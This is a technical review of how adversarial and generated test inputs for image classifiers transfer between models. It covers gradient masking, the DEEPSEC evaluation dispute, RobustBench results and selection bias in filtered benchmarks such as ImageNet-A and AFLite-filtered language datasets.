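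Riccio and Tonella provide an example where label errors alone would create a large gap in accuracy. They tested the generative method of Dunn and colleagues alongside DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels of an existing picture. On MNIST, 99% of the valid DLFuzz tests still showed the original digit, compared with 54% of the valid tests made by the generative method. A flawless digit classifier would therefore score 99% on one set and 54% on the other, so the 45-point difference would not be evidence that the methods find different faults.

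The size of this problem depends on the dataset and the generator. On SVHN, the rates were similarly low, at 50% for DLFuzz and 46% for the generative method. On ImageNet, they were 95% for DLFuzz and 100% for the generative method, but the sample was only 20 pictures per method. Riccio and Tonella also tried Sinvad, another method that uses BigGAN. The two human assessors agreed on only 10 of its 20 pictures, and they judged four of those 10 to show no real object. Riccio and Tonella think this happened because Sinvad, unlike the method of Dunn and colleagues, does not keep the generator's activations within the range seen in training.

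Automatic checks did not catch these errors. Riccio and Tonella used two programs that reject a picture if it looks too different from the training data, and on ImageNet both accepted every picture. Such programs cannot detect a lost label, because a good picture of the wrong object looks normal. A transfer experiment therefore needs people to check the semantic tests, or a generator that makes fewer errors. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human evaluations and found that diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, produced more valid failing tests for ImageNet than simpler generators.

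### The same wrong answer

In the 2021 experiment, any wrong label from the robust classifier counted as a transferred failure. But two classifiers are more likely to be wrong for the same reason if they give the same wrong label than if they give different ones.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) measured this kind of agreement on ImageNet. The researchers made pixel tests for VGG-16, a standard network, without aiming at a particular wrong label. They then calculated how often two networks that both mislabelled a picture gave it the same wrong label. Different networks tended to agree, even with 1,000 labels to choose from, and the researchers called this the "same mistake effect".

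*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that failures on ImageNet transfer far less often if the receiving classifier must give the specific wrong label that the search chose in advance. Because such transfers are rarer, many studies count any wrong answer and do not examine which labels the receiving classifiers gave.

Every test in the 2021 experiment had a chosen wrong label, so Dunn and colleagues could have reported how often the robust classifiers gave that label. A classifier that picked wrong labels at random would give the chosen one about once in 1,000 errors. That standard is too low for labels like "castle" and "palace", which classifiers confuse anyway. A better baseline would be how often the robust classifiers give the chosen label to the unaltered seeds.

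Agreement on the wrong label would still not prove that two classifiers share a fault. If an altered image of a castle now shows a palace, good classifiers will all answer "palace", and their correct answer will look like a shared mistake. Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet survey guards against this by including the classifier's label among the options it offers human assessors. Disagreement doesn't prove that the faults are different either, because two classifiers can rely on the same feature but associate it with different labels.

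### Faults that a person can see

Dunn and colleagues do not need the transfer experiment for faults like the planted reliance on the sky, because a tester can see the sky change between the seed and the semantic test. A pixel test may fail because of the same reliance, as in the example with the weight w. But it looks almost identical to its seed, so the tester learns nothing about the cause by comparing them.

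This supports a narrower claim than disjoint faults: semantic tests can reveal visible faults that pixel tests leave hidden, even if both kinds of test trigger them. The evidence comes from networks that Dunn and colleagues biased on purpose, so it is still unknown whether pixel tests would find the same faults in EfficientNet-B4.

### Experiments that could settle the question

A useful experiment could separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its size, but it would need small and large versions of both kinds of test, all made for the same standard classifier and measured by the same pixel norm. The two explanations predict different accuracies for the robust classifier on these tests.

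| Tests made for the standard classifier | Prediction if only size matters | Prediction if only kind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | High | High |
| Large pixel changes | Low | High |
| Small semantic changes | High | Low |
| Large semantic changes | Low | Low |

The 2021 experiment compared small pixel changes with large semantic ones, for which the explanation by kind of change and the explanation by size predict the same result. Existing evidence on the other two combinations conflicts. Large pixel changes did moderate harm in the experiment by Awad and colleagues, which favours the explanation by kind. But adversarial training helps against fine semantic changes, which may alter the pixels only slightly, and this favours the explanation by size.

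If the pixel changes were made as large as the semantic ones, the pixel tests would have label errors of their own. Dunn and colleagues cite a case in which a pixel change with an L2 norm of 22 completely altered what a picture showed. It would be safer to shrink the semantic changes, for example by limiting their pixel distance from the seed or by changing only the generator's later layers. But this might exclude the most interesting semantic changes, such as a dog moving across a lawn, which have no small version.

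Retraining on each kind of test would show more directly whether the same fix works for both. Adversarial training is already half of this experiment, since it trains a classifier on pixel changes and researchers can then measure the effect on semantic tests. The other half would be to train a copy of the same standard classifier on semantic tests and measure its accuracy on new pixel tests. If each kind of training helped only against its own kind of test, even at matched sizes, separate faults would be the most natural explanation. If semantic training also helped against pixel tests, at least some of the faults would probably be shared.

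A third copy, trained on the same number of unaltered pictures generated by BigGAN, would show how much of any improvement came from seeing such pictures at all. A fix can also make a classifier worse in other ways, as adversarial training did with coarse changes, so a lack of improvement could mean that a benefit and a harm had cancelled out.

Researchers could also try the transfer argument on a classifier whose fault they already know, such as the network that tells castles from palaces by the sky. They could make pixel and semantic tests for it and keep only those on which the sky's influence causes the error. They would then run these tests on an adversarially trained version of the network and on a version retrained with unbiased pictures. If the adversarially trained version did much better on the pixel tests than on the semantic ones, while the version retrained with unbiased pictures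 classified both sets correctly, a single fault would have produced the gap that Dunn and colleagues attribute to two faults.

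## Can a robust classifier be judged by tests that were never aimed at it?

Transferred tests are a poor measure of how well a classifier withstands the worst change within a budget. They can only overstate its accuracy under that change, often by a wide margin. But direct tests can also overstate it, and transferred tests have several times revealed that a direct search was not working.

### Why transferred tests can only overstate robustness

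For a picture x and a change δ, let c(x + δ) be 1 if the classifier labels the changed picture correctly and 0 if it does not. The classifier withstands every change within the budget ε only if c is always 1, so define

r(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of c(x + δ)

The average of r(x) over all the pictures is the worst-case accuracy. A transferred test applies one particular change, t, that a tester found using another classifier. If t lies within the budget, it is one of the changes that the minimum covers, so

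r(x) ≤ c(x + t)

Averaging both sides over the pictures gives

worst-case accuracy ≤ transferred accuracy

The argument holds however the tester found t, even if a direct search missed the most harmful change. But the inequality requires that the tests keep their correct labels and stay within the budget. For example, accuracy on tests with a budget of 16/255 sets no upper limit on worst-case accuracy at 4/255.

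Testing each picture several times gives a better estimate of worst-case accuracy than testing it once, if the tester combines the results picture by picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend counting a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on pictures 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and another fools it on pictures 3, 4 and 5. Its accuracy is 70% under each attack, so its average is also 70%. But it labels only five of the ten pictures correctly under both attacks, so its worst-case accuracy on the ten is at most 50%.

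### The dispute over DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC is a software platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019 for comparing attacks on image classifiers and defences against them. They made test inputs using an undefended classifier, then ran the same inputs on each defended one. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, objected to this design in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), arguing that a tester can measure a defence only with attacks made against it.

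He gave an analogy in a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). Computers store the bytes of a number in one of two standard orders. A new computer that put the least significant byte in the middle would stop all existing malware from running, but it would be no more secure, because attackers could rewrite their programs.

Carlini's second objection was that DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average accuracy over many attacks. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a high average may hide a serious weakness. This happened in a 2017 competition that also ranked defences by their average. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% on some attacks. Another entry stayed above 53% on every attack and would have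 won if the organisers had scored the worst case.

DEEPSEC also averaged over different norms. Carlini pointed out that its overall score corresponds to an attacker who picks a norm at random and then an attack at random, which no real attacker would do.

His third objection concerned threat models, which specify what an attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, is meant to resist L-infinity changes of up to about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. DEEPSEC also tested it on changes measured by other norms, and used L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times that limit. Some other DEEPSEC experiments allowed changes of 0.5, enough to turn any picture plain grey.

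Oversized budgets make a defence look weaker than its designers claimed, while replayed tests make it look stronger. Carlini found programming errors too. On MNIST, DEEPSEC reported that a one-step gradient search fooled a classifier 30.4% of the time, but his own version of the search fooled the same classifier 66% of the time. With errors in both directions, a reader cannot correct DEEPSEC's figures by simply assuming that they are too high. (He also criticised the unequal numbers of tests behind some of its percentages.)

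The owner of the DEEPSEC repository, writing as one of the paper's authors, replied on GitHub that the paper had described its attacks as "non-adaptive and white-box", meaning that the attacker knows everything about the classifier but is unaware of any defence. The owner added that an adaptive attack, one redesigned to overcome a particular defence, depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove such an attack is the best possible.

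The point about skill is fair, since every search gives only an upper bound on robustness. But a direct test does not have to be adaptive. In his critique of DEEPSEC, Carlini asked for its attacks to be run on each defended classifier, unmodified if necessary. This is usually easy for an adversarially trained classifier, because the training changes the network's parameters but leaves its gradients available to an ordinary search.

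In the critique, Carlini conceded that it "might be of some interest" whether attacks transfer from undefended to defended models. On GitHub, he wrote that DEEPSEC's basic idea would have been sound if the paper had presented its results as measurements of transfer. He asked for the term "transfer-only" to appear in the abstract and alongside every general conclusion. He noted that a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

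By this standard, Dunn and colleagues used replay soundly in their 2021 experiment, because they reported their figures as accuracies on transferred tests, not as a measure of security.

### When transferred tests beat direct ones

A perfect direct search would fool a classifier on at least as many pictures as transferred tests within the same budget do, because it could find those tests itself. If the transferred tests fool the classifier more often, the direct search must have missed failures, usually because of gradient masking.

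Tramèr and colleagues found an example in an Inception v3, a convolutional network that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. To save time, those researchers had perturbed each training picture with only one gradient step, within an L-infinity budget of 16/256. They found that the network resisted one-step tests and expected it to resist transferred ones too. The table shows how often this network and a standard Inception v3 gave a wrong label.

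| Test | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Direct, one gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Transferred from a standard Inception v4, one step | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Direct, two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Direct, random step and then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The adversarially trained network seems to have lost almost no accuracy when judged by the one-step direct test, but it made about 10 more errors per 100 pictures on the transferred tests, which were created without using its gradients.

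Tramèr and colleagues explain that one-step training can succeed in two ways. The network may become resistant to all changes within the budget, or its loss may curve so sharply around each picture that the gradient there poorly predicts which larger changes do harm. Their measurements suggest the second, because the one-step search reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step search could reach on the standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one.

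A small random step before the gradient step moves the picture out of the sharply curved region. Adding this step raised the adversarially trained network's error on direct tests from 26.6% to 64.8% with the same total budget. The combination also caused more errors than two gradient steps, so for this network a random first step was more useful than following the gradient.

Masked gradients also make a classifier a poor source of tests. One-step tests made for the standard Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on a standard Inception v4, while those made for the adversarially trained v3 caused a 31.1% error rate. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the search failed on the source classifier, not that the receiving classifier is robust.

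Gradient masking was common in the defences of the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference that their designers had presented as robust to direct attacks. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which the defence's own design hides or distorts. The team's new attacks overcame six of these defences completely and one partially.

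One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the value usually leaves the row the same, so an ordinary gradient search has no useful gradient to follow. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they attacked the classifier directly, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. But inputs made to fool an adversarially trained network without the encoding cut the accuracy to 67%.

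Athalye and colleagues then built a better direct search, which computes the classifier's answer with the real encoding but follows the gradient of a smooth approximation. This reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% they report for adversarial training without the encoding. The transferred tests had rightly cast doubt on the 80%, but accuracy on them was still more than twice the accuracy under the better search.

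This check can reveal gradient masking but cannot rule it out. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes a defence and uses this check as one of several. It reports that transferred tests were weaker than direct ones, that searches with more steps were stronger than those with fewer, and that a gradient-free search did not do much better than gradient-based ones. Passing only the first check would be weak evidence against gradient masking, because transferred tests from an unsuitable source may fail even if the direct search is failing too.

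Gradient masking can also come from a programming mistake. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found clear signs of masked gradients in SABRE, a defence presented at a major security conference that year. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced SABRE's accuracy under attack to 0%.

These cases matter for the 2021 experiment because Wong and colleagues trained one of its two robust classifiers with a single gradient step. But neither classifier shows the warning sign. Direct searches had reduced their accuracy to about 35% and 30%, slightly below the lowest accuracies that Dunn and colleagues measured on transferred pixel tests, although the two sets of measurements used different pictures.

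The margin is only one or two points for the tests made for the standard ResNet-50. This is surprising because in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, such tests almost never fooled a robust ResNet-50, while direct tests fooled it about a third of the time. Larger pixel budgets or harder starting pictures in 2021 could explain the difference.

### The best known accuracies

The RobustBench leaderboard tests classifiers directly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four search methods. One of them, the Square attack, needs no gradients, which helps expose gradient masking. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy measured as the "best known robust accuracy".

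On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the highest such figure is 73.71%, for a network that labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its training data included 300 million synthetic pictures. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is listed at 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, the best accuracy listed by RobustBench is 42.66%.

The ImageNet figures are lower than those for CIFAR-10, even though the budget is only 4/255. Swin-L, a large transformer, ranked first with about 59.6% in the standings that *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used. The leaderboard may lag behind current research, because *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust classifiers in its main CIFAR-10 table, none from after 2024.

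The second-ranked classifier in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table shows why one direct search is not enough. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An adaptive attack then lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, using the technique of Athalye and colleagues, which takes the gradient from a smooth approximation.

In the other entry, researchers had added a new component to an existing robust network. The modification appeared to improve accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28% under AutoAttack. When the evaluators added tests transferred from the original network, the modified version's accuracy fell to 64.20%, slightly below the original's. As with thermometer encoding, the transferred tests that revealed the problem came from a robust source.

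A stronger direct search can change which of two classifiers looks more robust, even without any sign of masking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet pictures under a 100-step PGD search and under AutoAttack, which is stronger. One wide ResNet scored 48.4% under PGD, ahead of a small transformer at 46.0%. Under AutoAttack the transformer was ahead, with 43.1% to the ResNet's 42.4%.

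### Does robustness to direct tests predict robustness to other attacks?

Djilani and colleagues studied how well classifiers from RobustBench withstand black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the network's parameters. Some attacks alter pictures to fool a source classifier, then try them on the classifier under attack. Others query the classifier under attack, submitting many altered pictures and using its answers to improve the next attempt. The main comparison covers 14 attacks and nine robust classifiers, although the abstract gives the totals as 13 attacks and eight defences.

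The first experiment compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV, a transfer method that generates adversarial images using many slight variants of the source network, fooled the standard classifier on 90% of pictures. No attack fooled the robust classifier on more than 17%. The most successful attack against it was Square, which relies entirely on querying the classifier under attack.

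The next table gives attack success rates against seven of the nine robust classifiers, where a success means that the attack changed the classifier's answer. BASES transfers tests from a group of standard classifiers and uses queries to decide how much weight to give each one.

| Robust classifier | AutoAttack (direct) | LGV (transferred) | BASES (transferred, with queries) | Square (queries only) |
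|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 2.27% | 2.36% | 20.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 2.92% | 2.83% | 16.05% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 2.58% | 2.35% | 15.09% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 0.92% | 1.38% | 8.90% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 0.91% | 0.96% | 8.71% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 1.03% | 1.26% | 8.65% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 1.07% | 1.16% | 8.56% |

The three ResNets had ordinary adversarial training. The other four classifiers had a more elaborate version, with extensive pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures), and they resisted AutoAttack much better. All 14 black-box attacks were also less successful against each of these four than against any of the ResNets. So across the two groups, robustness to direct tests predicted robustness to the other attacks well.

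Within each group, AutoAttack's success rate predicted the results of Square but not those of the transferred tests. Square's success rates fall in the same order as AutoAttack's, although the last three differ by only about as much as repeated runs do. Some agreement is expected because Square is part of AutoAttack. Among the ResNets, LGV, one of the transferred tests, was least successful against the ResNet-18, which AutoAttack fooled most often.

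Architecture may also explain part of the difference between the groups. LGV's source was a standard WideResNet-50-2, which is more closely related to the ResNets than to the newer designs. Similarity to the source cannot explain Square's results, since Square has no source classifier.

Robustness to direct attacks predicted much less well how often transferred attacks would succeed. AutoAttack fooled the robust ResNet-50 about 15 times as often as LGV did, and Swin-L about 25 times as often. A tester who saw only the LGV results might conclude that all seven classifiers were nearly invulnerable.

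One of the remaining two classifiers, which combines the answers of a robust network and a standard one, was a clear exception to the pattern. It ranked second on the leaderboard, yet several transfer methods fooled it more often than they fooled the ordinary adversarially trained ResNets. Djilani and colleagues suggest that tests made for standard networks still work on its standard half.

They also repeated the attacks with robust sources, and BASES fooled Swin-L on 12.55% of pictures instead of 1.26%, still less than half of AutoAttack's rate. Against a standard ResNet-50, robust sources lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points on average. Awad and colleagues had found that robust sources also worked better against standard classifiers, but they used a budget four times as large.

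### When transferred tests answer the right question

Transferred tests are appropriate when the attacker has no access to the classifier. For this situation, Tramèr and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training that trains a network partly on inputs made to fool other, fixed networks. They then ran 20 transferred attacks on each network and recorded the highest error rate. For Inception v3, this rate fell from 40.8% with the earlier one-step training to 33.4% with the new method, although the error on unaltered pictures rose from 22.0% to 24.2%.

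Direct tests with a random first step fooled the network about as often under the new method as before, so the method is an improvement only if attackers cannot obtain the network. In the 2017 competition, Tramèr and colleagues released their model after the first round, and other contestants then attacked it directly.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the classifier's architecture and training method and submit queries to it. Such an attacker could train a similar robust classifier and use it to make adversarial inputs. Testing only with inputs made for standard classifiers would understate this danger, so a realistic evaluation should also include inputs made for robust classifiers and query-based attacks such as Square.

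Replay is also the right method for a regression suite, a stored set of tests that engineers rerun whenever they change a program. If an earlier version of a classifier mislabelled 500 pictures, the engineers may only want to know how many of those pictures the new version gets wrong. Accuracy on the suite gives them that exact number, which a direct search for new failures would not.

A new search, unlike the suite, can show whether retraining has created new weaknesses or only moved the old ones to slightly different pictures. It did so for the digit classifier that Dunn and colleagues repeatedly retrained.

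## How does choosing only inputs that fooled one model bias the comparison?

If a test suite contains only inputs that one classifier got wrong, that source classifier scores 0% on it, however good it is. Any other classifier scores above zero if it labels even one test correctly. In the 2021 experiment, the source scored 100% before the search and 0% after it because of how the seeds and tests were selected, so neither figure measures its quality.

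### A score that measures overlap

On a suite made only of the source's failures, the receiving classifier's accuracy is one minus the chance that it fails where the source fails:

transferred accuracy = 1 − P(both fail) / P(source fails)

Suppose a source classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 pictures, and a tester keeps only those 200. The table shows how three other classifiers would score on them.

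| Receiving classifier | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with the source | Score on the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the source, independent errors | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| As accurate as the source, mostly shared errors | 200 | 150 | 25% |
| Less accurate than the source, independent errors | 300 | 60 | 70% |

The first two classifiers are equally accurate on the full set, but their scores on the suite differ by 55 points. The third is the least accurate on the full set, yet it scores well above the second on the suite because it makes different mistakes from the source. If the tester had kept the first classifier's failures instead, that classifier would have scored 0% and the source 80%.

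Real classifiers are closer to the second row than to the first. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers largely get the same pictures right and wrong. If two classifiers with accuracies a and b made independent errors, they would both be right or both be wrong on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pictures. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), the actual fraction on ImageNet is about 0.25 higher.

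For two classifiers that are each 75% accurate, this raises the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong from 62.5% to about 87.5%. They then differ on about 12.5% of the pictures, and each is right alone on half of those, or 6.25%. Each classifier fails on 25% of the pictures, so each would score 6.25 / 25 = 25% on the other's failures, compared with 75% if their errors were independent.

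The same work found that when two classifiers differ in accuracy, the weaker one is rarely right where the stronger one is wrong. If the test inputs are chosen because they fooled the stronger classifier, the weaker one may therefore score almost as badly on them, which hides how much worse it is in general.

### Two attacks scored on different samples

DEEPSEC's results contain a less obvious version of the problem. DEEPSEC tested the defended classifiers only on inputs that had fooled the undefended one. The LLC attack takes a single gradient step towards the label that the classifier rates least likely. ILLC repeats the step many times and is much stronger. Yet DEEPSEC reported that LLC fooled an adversarially trained classifier 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%.

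Carlini pointed out that the two percentages come from different samples.

| Attack | Inputs that fooled the undefended classifier, out of 1,000 | Reported success against the robust classifier | Approximate number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 39% | 52 |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 |

ILLC produced about three times as many successful inputs as LLC, but its transfer rate is less than half as high. A weak attack such as LLC probably succeeds mainly on pictures that the undefended classifier was already close to mislabelling, and such pictures tend to be hard for other classifiers too. ILLC's sample also includes easier pictures, which lower its transfer rate.

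The counts do not prove that ILLC is better against this classifier either, because the results leave out the other 866 LLC inputs. If 111 of them (12.8%) had fooled the robust classifier, the attacks would have tied. That is plausible, because the robust CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of unaltered pictures. DEEPSEC would have had to score both attacks on all 1,000 pictures to rank them.

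Carlini also blames the experimental design for a result on MNIST in which attacks succeeded less often with an L-infinity budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so a competent attacker should never do worse with it. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's one-step gradient attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is enough random variation to make many of the differences between attacks meaningless.

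The 2021 comparison of pixel and semantic tests could have the same weakness if one kind of search succeeded on more seeds than the other, because the two suites would then differ in difficulty from the start. Otherwise, keeping only inputs that fooled the source classifier does not favour either kind of test. The robust classifier's score on each suite shows how far its errors overlap with the source's. The selection is a much bigger problem when someone uses such a suite to rank the classifiers themselves.

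### Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

Selecting inputs that fooled one model can bias the comparison even if nobody alters a picture. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that fool a ResNet-50. They downloaded pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50s. They discarded a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each mistake could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the networks' filter and 80 ended up in the final set.

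The table shows how other classifiers did. On ordinary pictures of the same classes, ordinary classifiers are usually at least 90% accurate.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| New ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 2.17% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.68% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |

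If DenseNet-121's errors were independent of the filter's, it would have scored about 90%. Instead, it did no better than a new ResNet-50, so sharing the filter's architecture did not noticeably lower accuracy further. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that classifiers have shared weaknesses, such as taking a hummingbird feeder as a sign of a hummingbird. They estimate that people label about 90% of the pictures correctly, so bad labels cannot explain such low scores.

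ImageNet-A is still a poor way to compare a ResNet-50 with other networks. AlexNet is much older and less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the two score almost the same on this set. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which covers 204 ImageNet classifiers, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) show that the problem is general. On most of the other new test sets they tried, accuracy rose steadily with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-A, the curve has a "knee" at the ResNet-50's accuracy. Weaker classifiers score close to chance, and the scores of stronger ones rise steeply.

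We would expect the knee if weaker classifiers rarely succeed where stronger ones fail. Removing the inputs that the ResNet-50 classified correctly also removed nearly all the inputs that a weaker network could classify correctly. A better network still gets some of the remaining inputs right, so its advantage looks larger than it would on an unfiltered set.

The adversarially trained network in the table comes from Wong and colleagues, who also trained one of the robust classifiers in the 2021 experiment. Despite its robustness to pixel changes, it scored half a point lower than the new ResNet-50 on these photographs. That difference is only about 37 pictures, and all weak networks score near zero on ImageNet-A, so the dataset cannot show whether adversarial training makes such mistakes more common.

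### Filtering language tests

Language researchers have studied this bias more systematically, because they often make existing tests harder by removing the questions that a strong model finds easy. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues asked whether the filtered tests are fair to the model that did the filtering. They used 18 language models, each as both a filter and a model under test, and four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense.

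Their filter, an adapted version of an algorithm called AFLite, works as follows:

1. Train the filtering model briefly on part of the training data, and use it to convert every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these lists, each with a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove the test questions that most of the simple classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round removes few of them.

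Phang and colleagues trained the models they tested separately from the copies used in the filter, so they never tested a model on questions selected using its own final answers. They averaged the results over three training runs and three runs of the filter.

Stronger filters made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the two sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the filter, especially on the sentence datasets.

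Some of this reordering may be noise, since a few questions can move a model several places when all the models score between 35% and 45%. But noise should move models up as often as down. Phang and colleagues found instead that when a model faced questions filtered by its own pretrained version, it nearly always fell several places and never rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall.

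Similar signs of bias appear in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote specifically to fool a model. In its second and third rounds, the writers worked against RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about as well as guessing on those questions, but a separately trained RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this, since a model that finds every question impossible should still guess right a third of the time. The writers had collected questions on which RoBERTa-Large's best guess was wrong.

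The filters also kept more questions that human annotators disagreed on, and stronger filters kept more of them. Some of the remaining "errors" may therefore be reasonable answers, as with generated pictures that no longer match their labels. Phang and colleagues do not reject filtered tests, but they advise against using the filtering model to measure how difficult the filtered test is.

### When several models choose the tests

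One remedy is to let a panel of models vote on which questions to keep, instead of a single model. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, worked out how much bias remains. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question if fewer than half of the panel answer it correctly. One member's vote matters only when the other votes leave the question one correct answer away from being removed. The question then stays if that member gets it wrong and is removed if the member gets it right. If the benchmark later scores the same answers it used for the vote, a member's own vote can therefore lower its score but never raise it.

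Li measured this penalty by comparing each panel member's score on questions chosen with its own vote to its score on questions chosen with an outside model's vote in its place. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the penalty was 4.07 points for a panel of 8 models and 0.39 points for a panel of 96. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it was 6.48 points for 8 models and 1.03 for 64. A transferred suite is the extreme case, a panel of one. The source model scores zero on it because only inputs that fooled that model were chosen, so the penalty is the entire score it would have had on some other model's failures.

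The bias also affected answers that were not used in the vote. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats. When the panel of 8 voted with its answers in one format and Li scored its answers in the other, members still lost 1.24 points, about a third of the direct penalty. Models related to the panel's members also lost points, but fewer. When a family supplied four of the eight panel members instead of one, its models outside the panel scored 0.66 points lower, after allowing for changes in comparable models.

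Models related to the one that was fooled probably do worse on these inputs because they make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate or share characteristics. In one dataset, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

Li also examined MMLU-Pro, which leaves out MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight models were from the Llama-2 family. On the remaining MMLU questions, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order had clearly reversed, and in every pair the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2. Other questions were removed in a later review, so filtering with those eight models may not be the only cause.

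Most of the other changes in order were among models that were close to guessing on the remaining questions, which supports the idea that noise explains part of the reordering Phang and colleagues found. Among 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random sets of questions.

Selection can also favour the models used to choose the inputs. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusal is the correct response, so every question kept was one that some of these families had already handled correctly. The paper checked whether this gave them an advantage. Two families did score higher, but both were already known for strong safety training, so the bias is hard to separate from real quality.

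### How many of a network's faults do another's tests find?

Engineers may also reuse tests to save time, since generating a new suite for every network is slow. In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) studied when a suite made for one network can replace one made for another. They asked how many kinds of fault the borrowed suite would reveal, rather than how many failures it would cause.

Their image experiments used CIFAR-10 and five network designs, each trained ten times from different random starting values. They made 1,000 tests per network with each of two methods. One adds small changes to the pixels, and the other is the generative method of Dunn and colleagues. To find the fault types, they ran the tests on the network under evaluation, kept those that failed and grouped them by the network's internal features, the correct label and the predicted label. Each group counts as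 one fault type. The measure of success is

coverage = (fault types found by both suites) / (fault types found by the network's own suite)

If a network's own suite reveals 20 fault types and a borrowed suite reveals 7 of them, the coverage is 35%.

Tambon and colleagues checked their groups of failures by retraining. This is close to the idea that failures share a fault if one fix corrects them all. They added 85% of one group to a network's training data, then tested the network on the rest of that group and on the other groups. For the generative tests, accuracy was between 33% and 94% on the rest of the same group, but only 6% to 11% on average on the others. The groups are imperfect, but retraining on one did little to correct failures in the others.

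To choose which suite to borrow, they tried six measures of how similar two networks are. Three compare the networks' internal activations on the training pictures, and three compare their outputs or accuracies. No measure was best in every case. PWCCA, which finds combinations of activations in one network that rise and fall with combinations in the other, was the most reliable for the generative tests.

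With a suite chosen by PWCCA, average coverage ranged from 23% to 35% for the generative tests and from 31% to 46% for the pixel tests, depending on the network design. So even between ordinary networks trained on the same data, one network's failures reveal, on average, fewer than half of another's fault types. Combining four suites raised typical coverage to between 58% and 83%. Which suites were chosen mattered less than how many. For the generative tests, four well-chosen suites covered only 1 to 6 percentage points more than four random ones.

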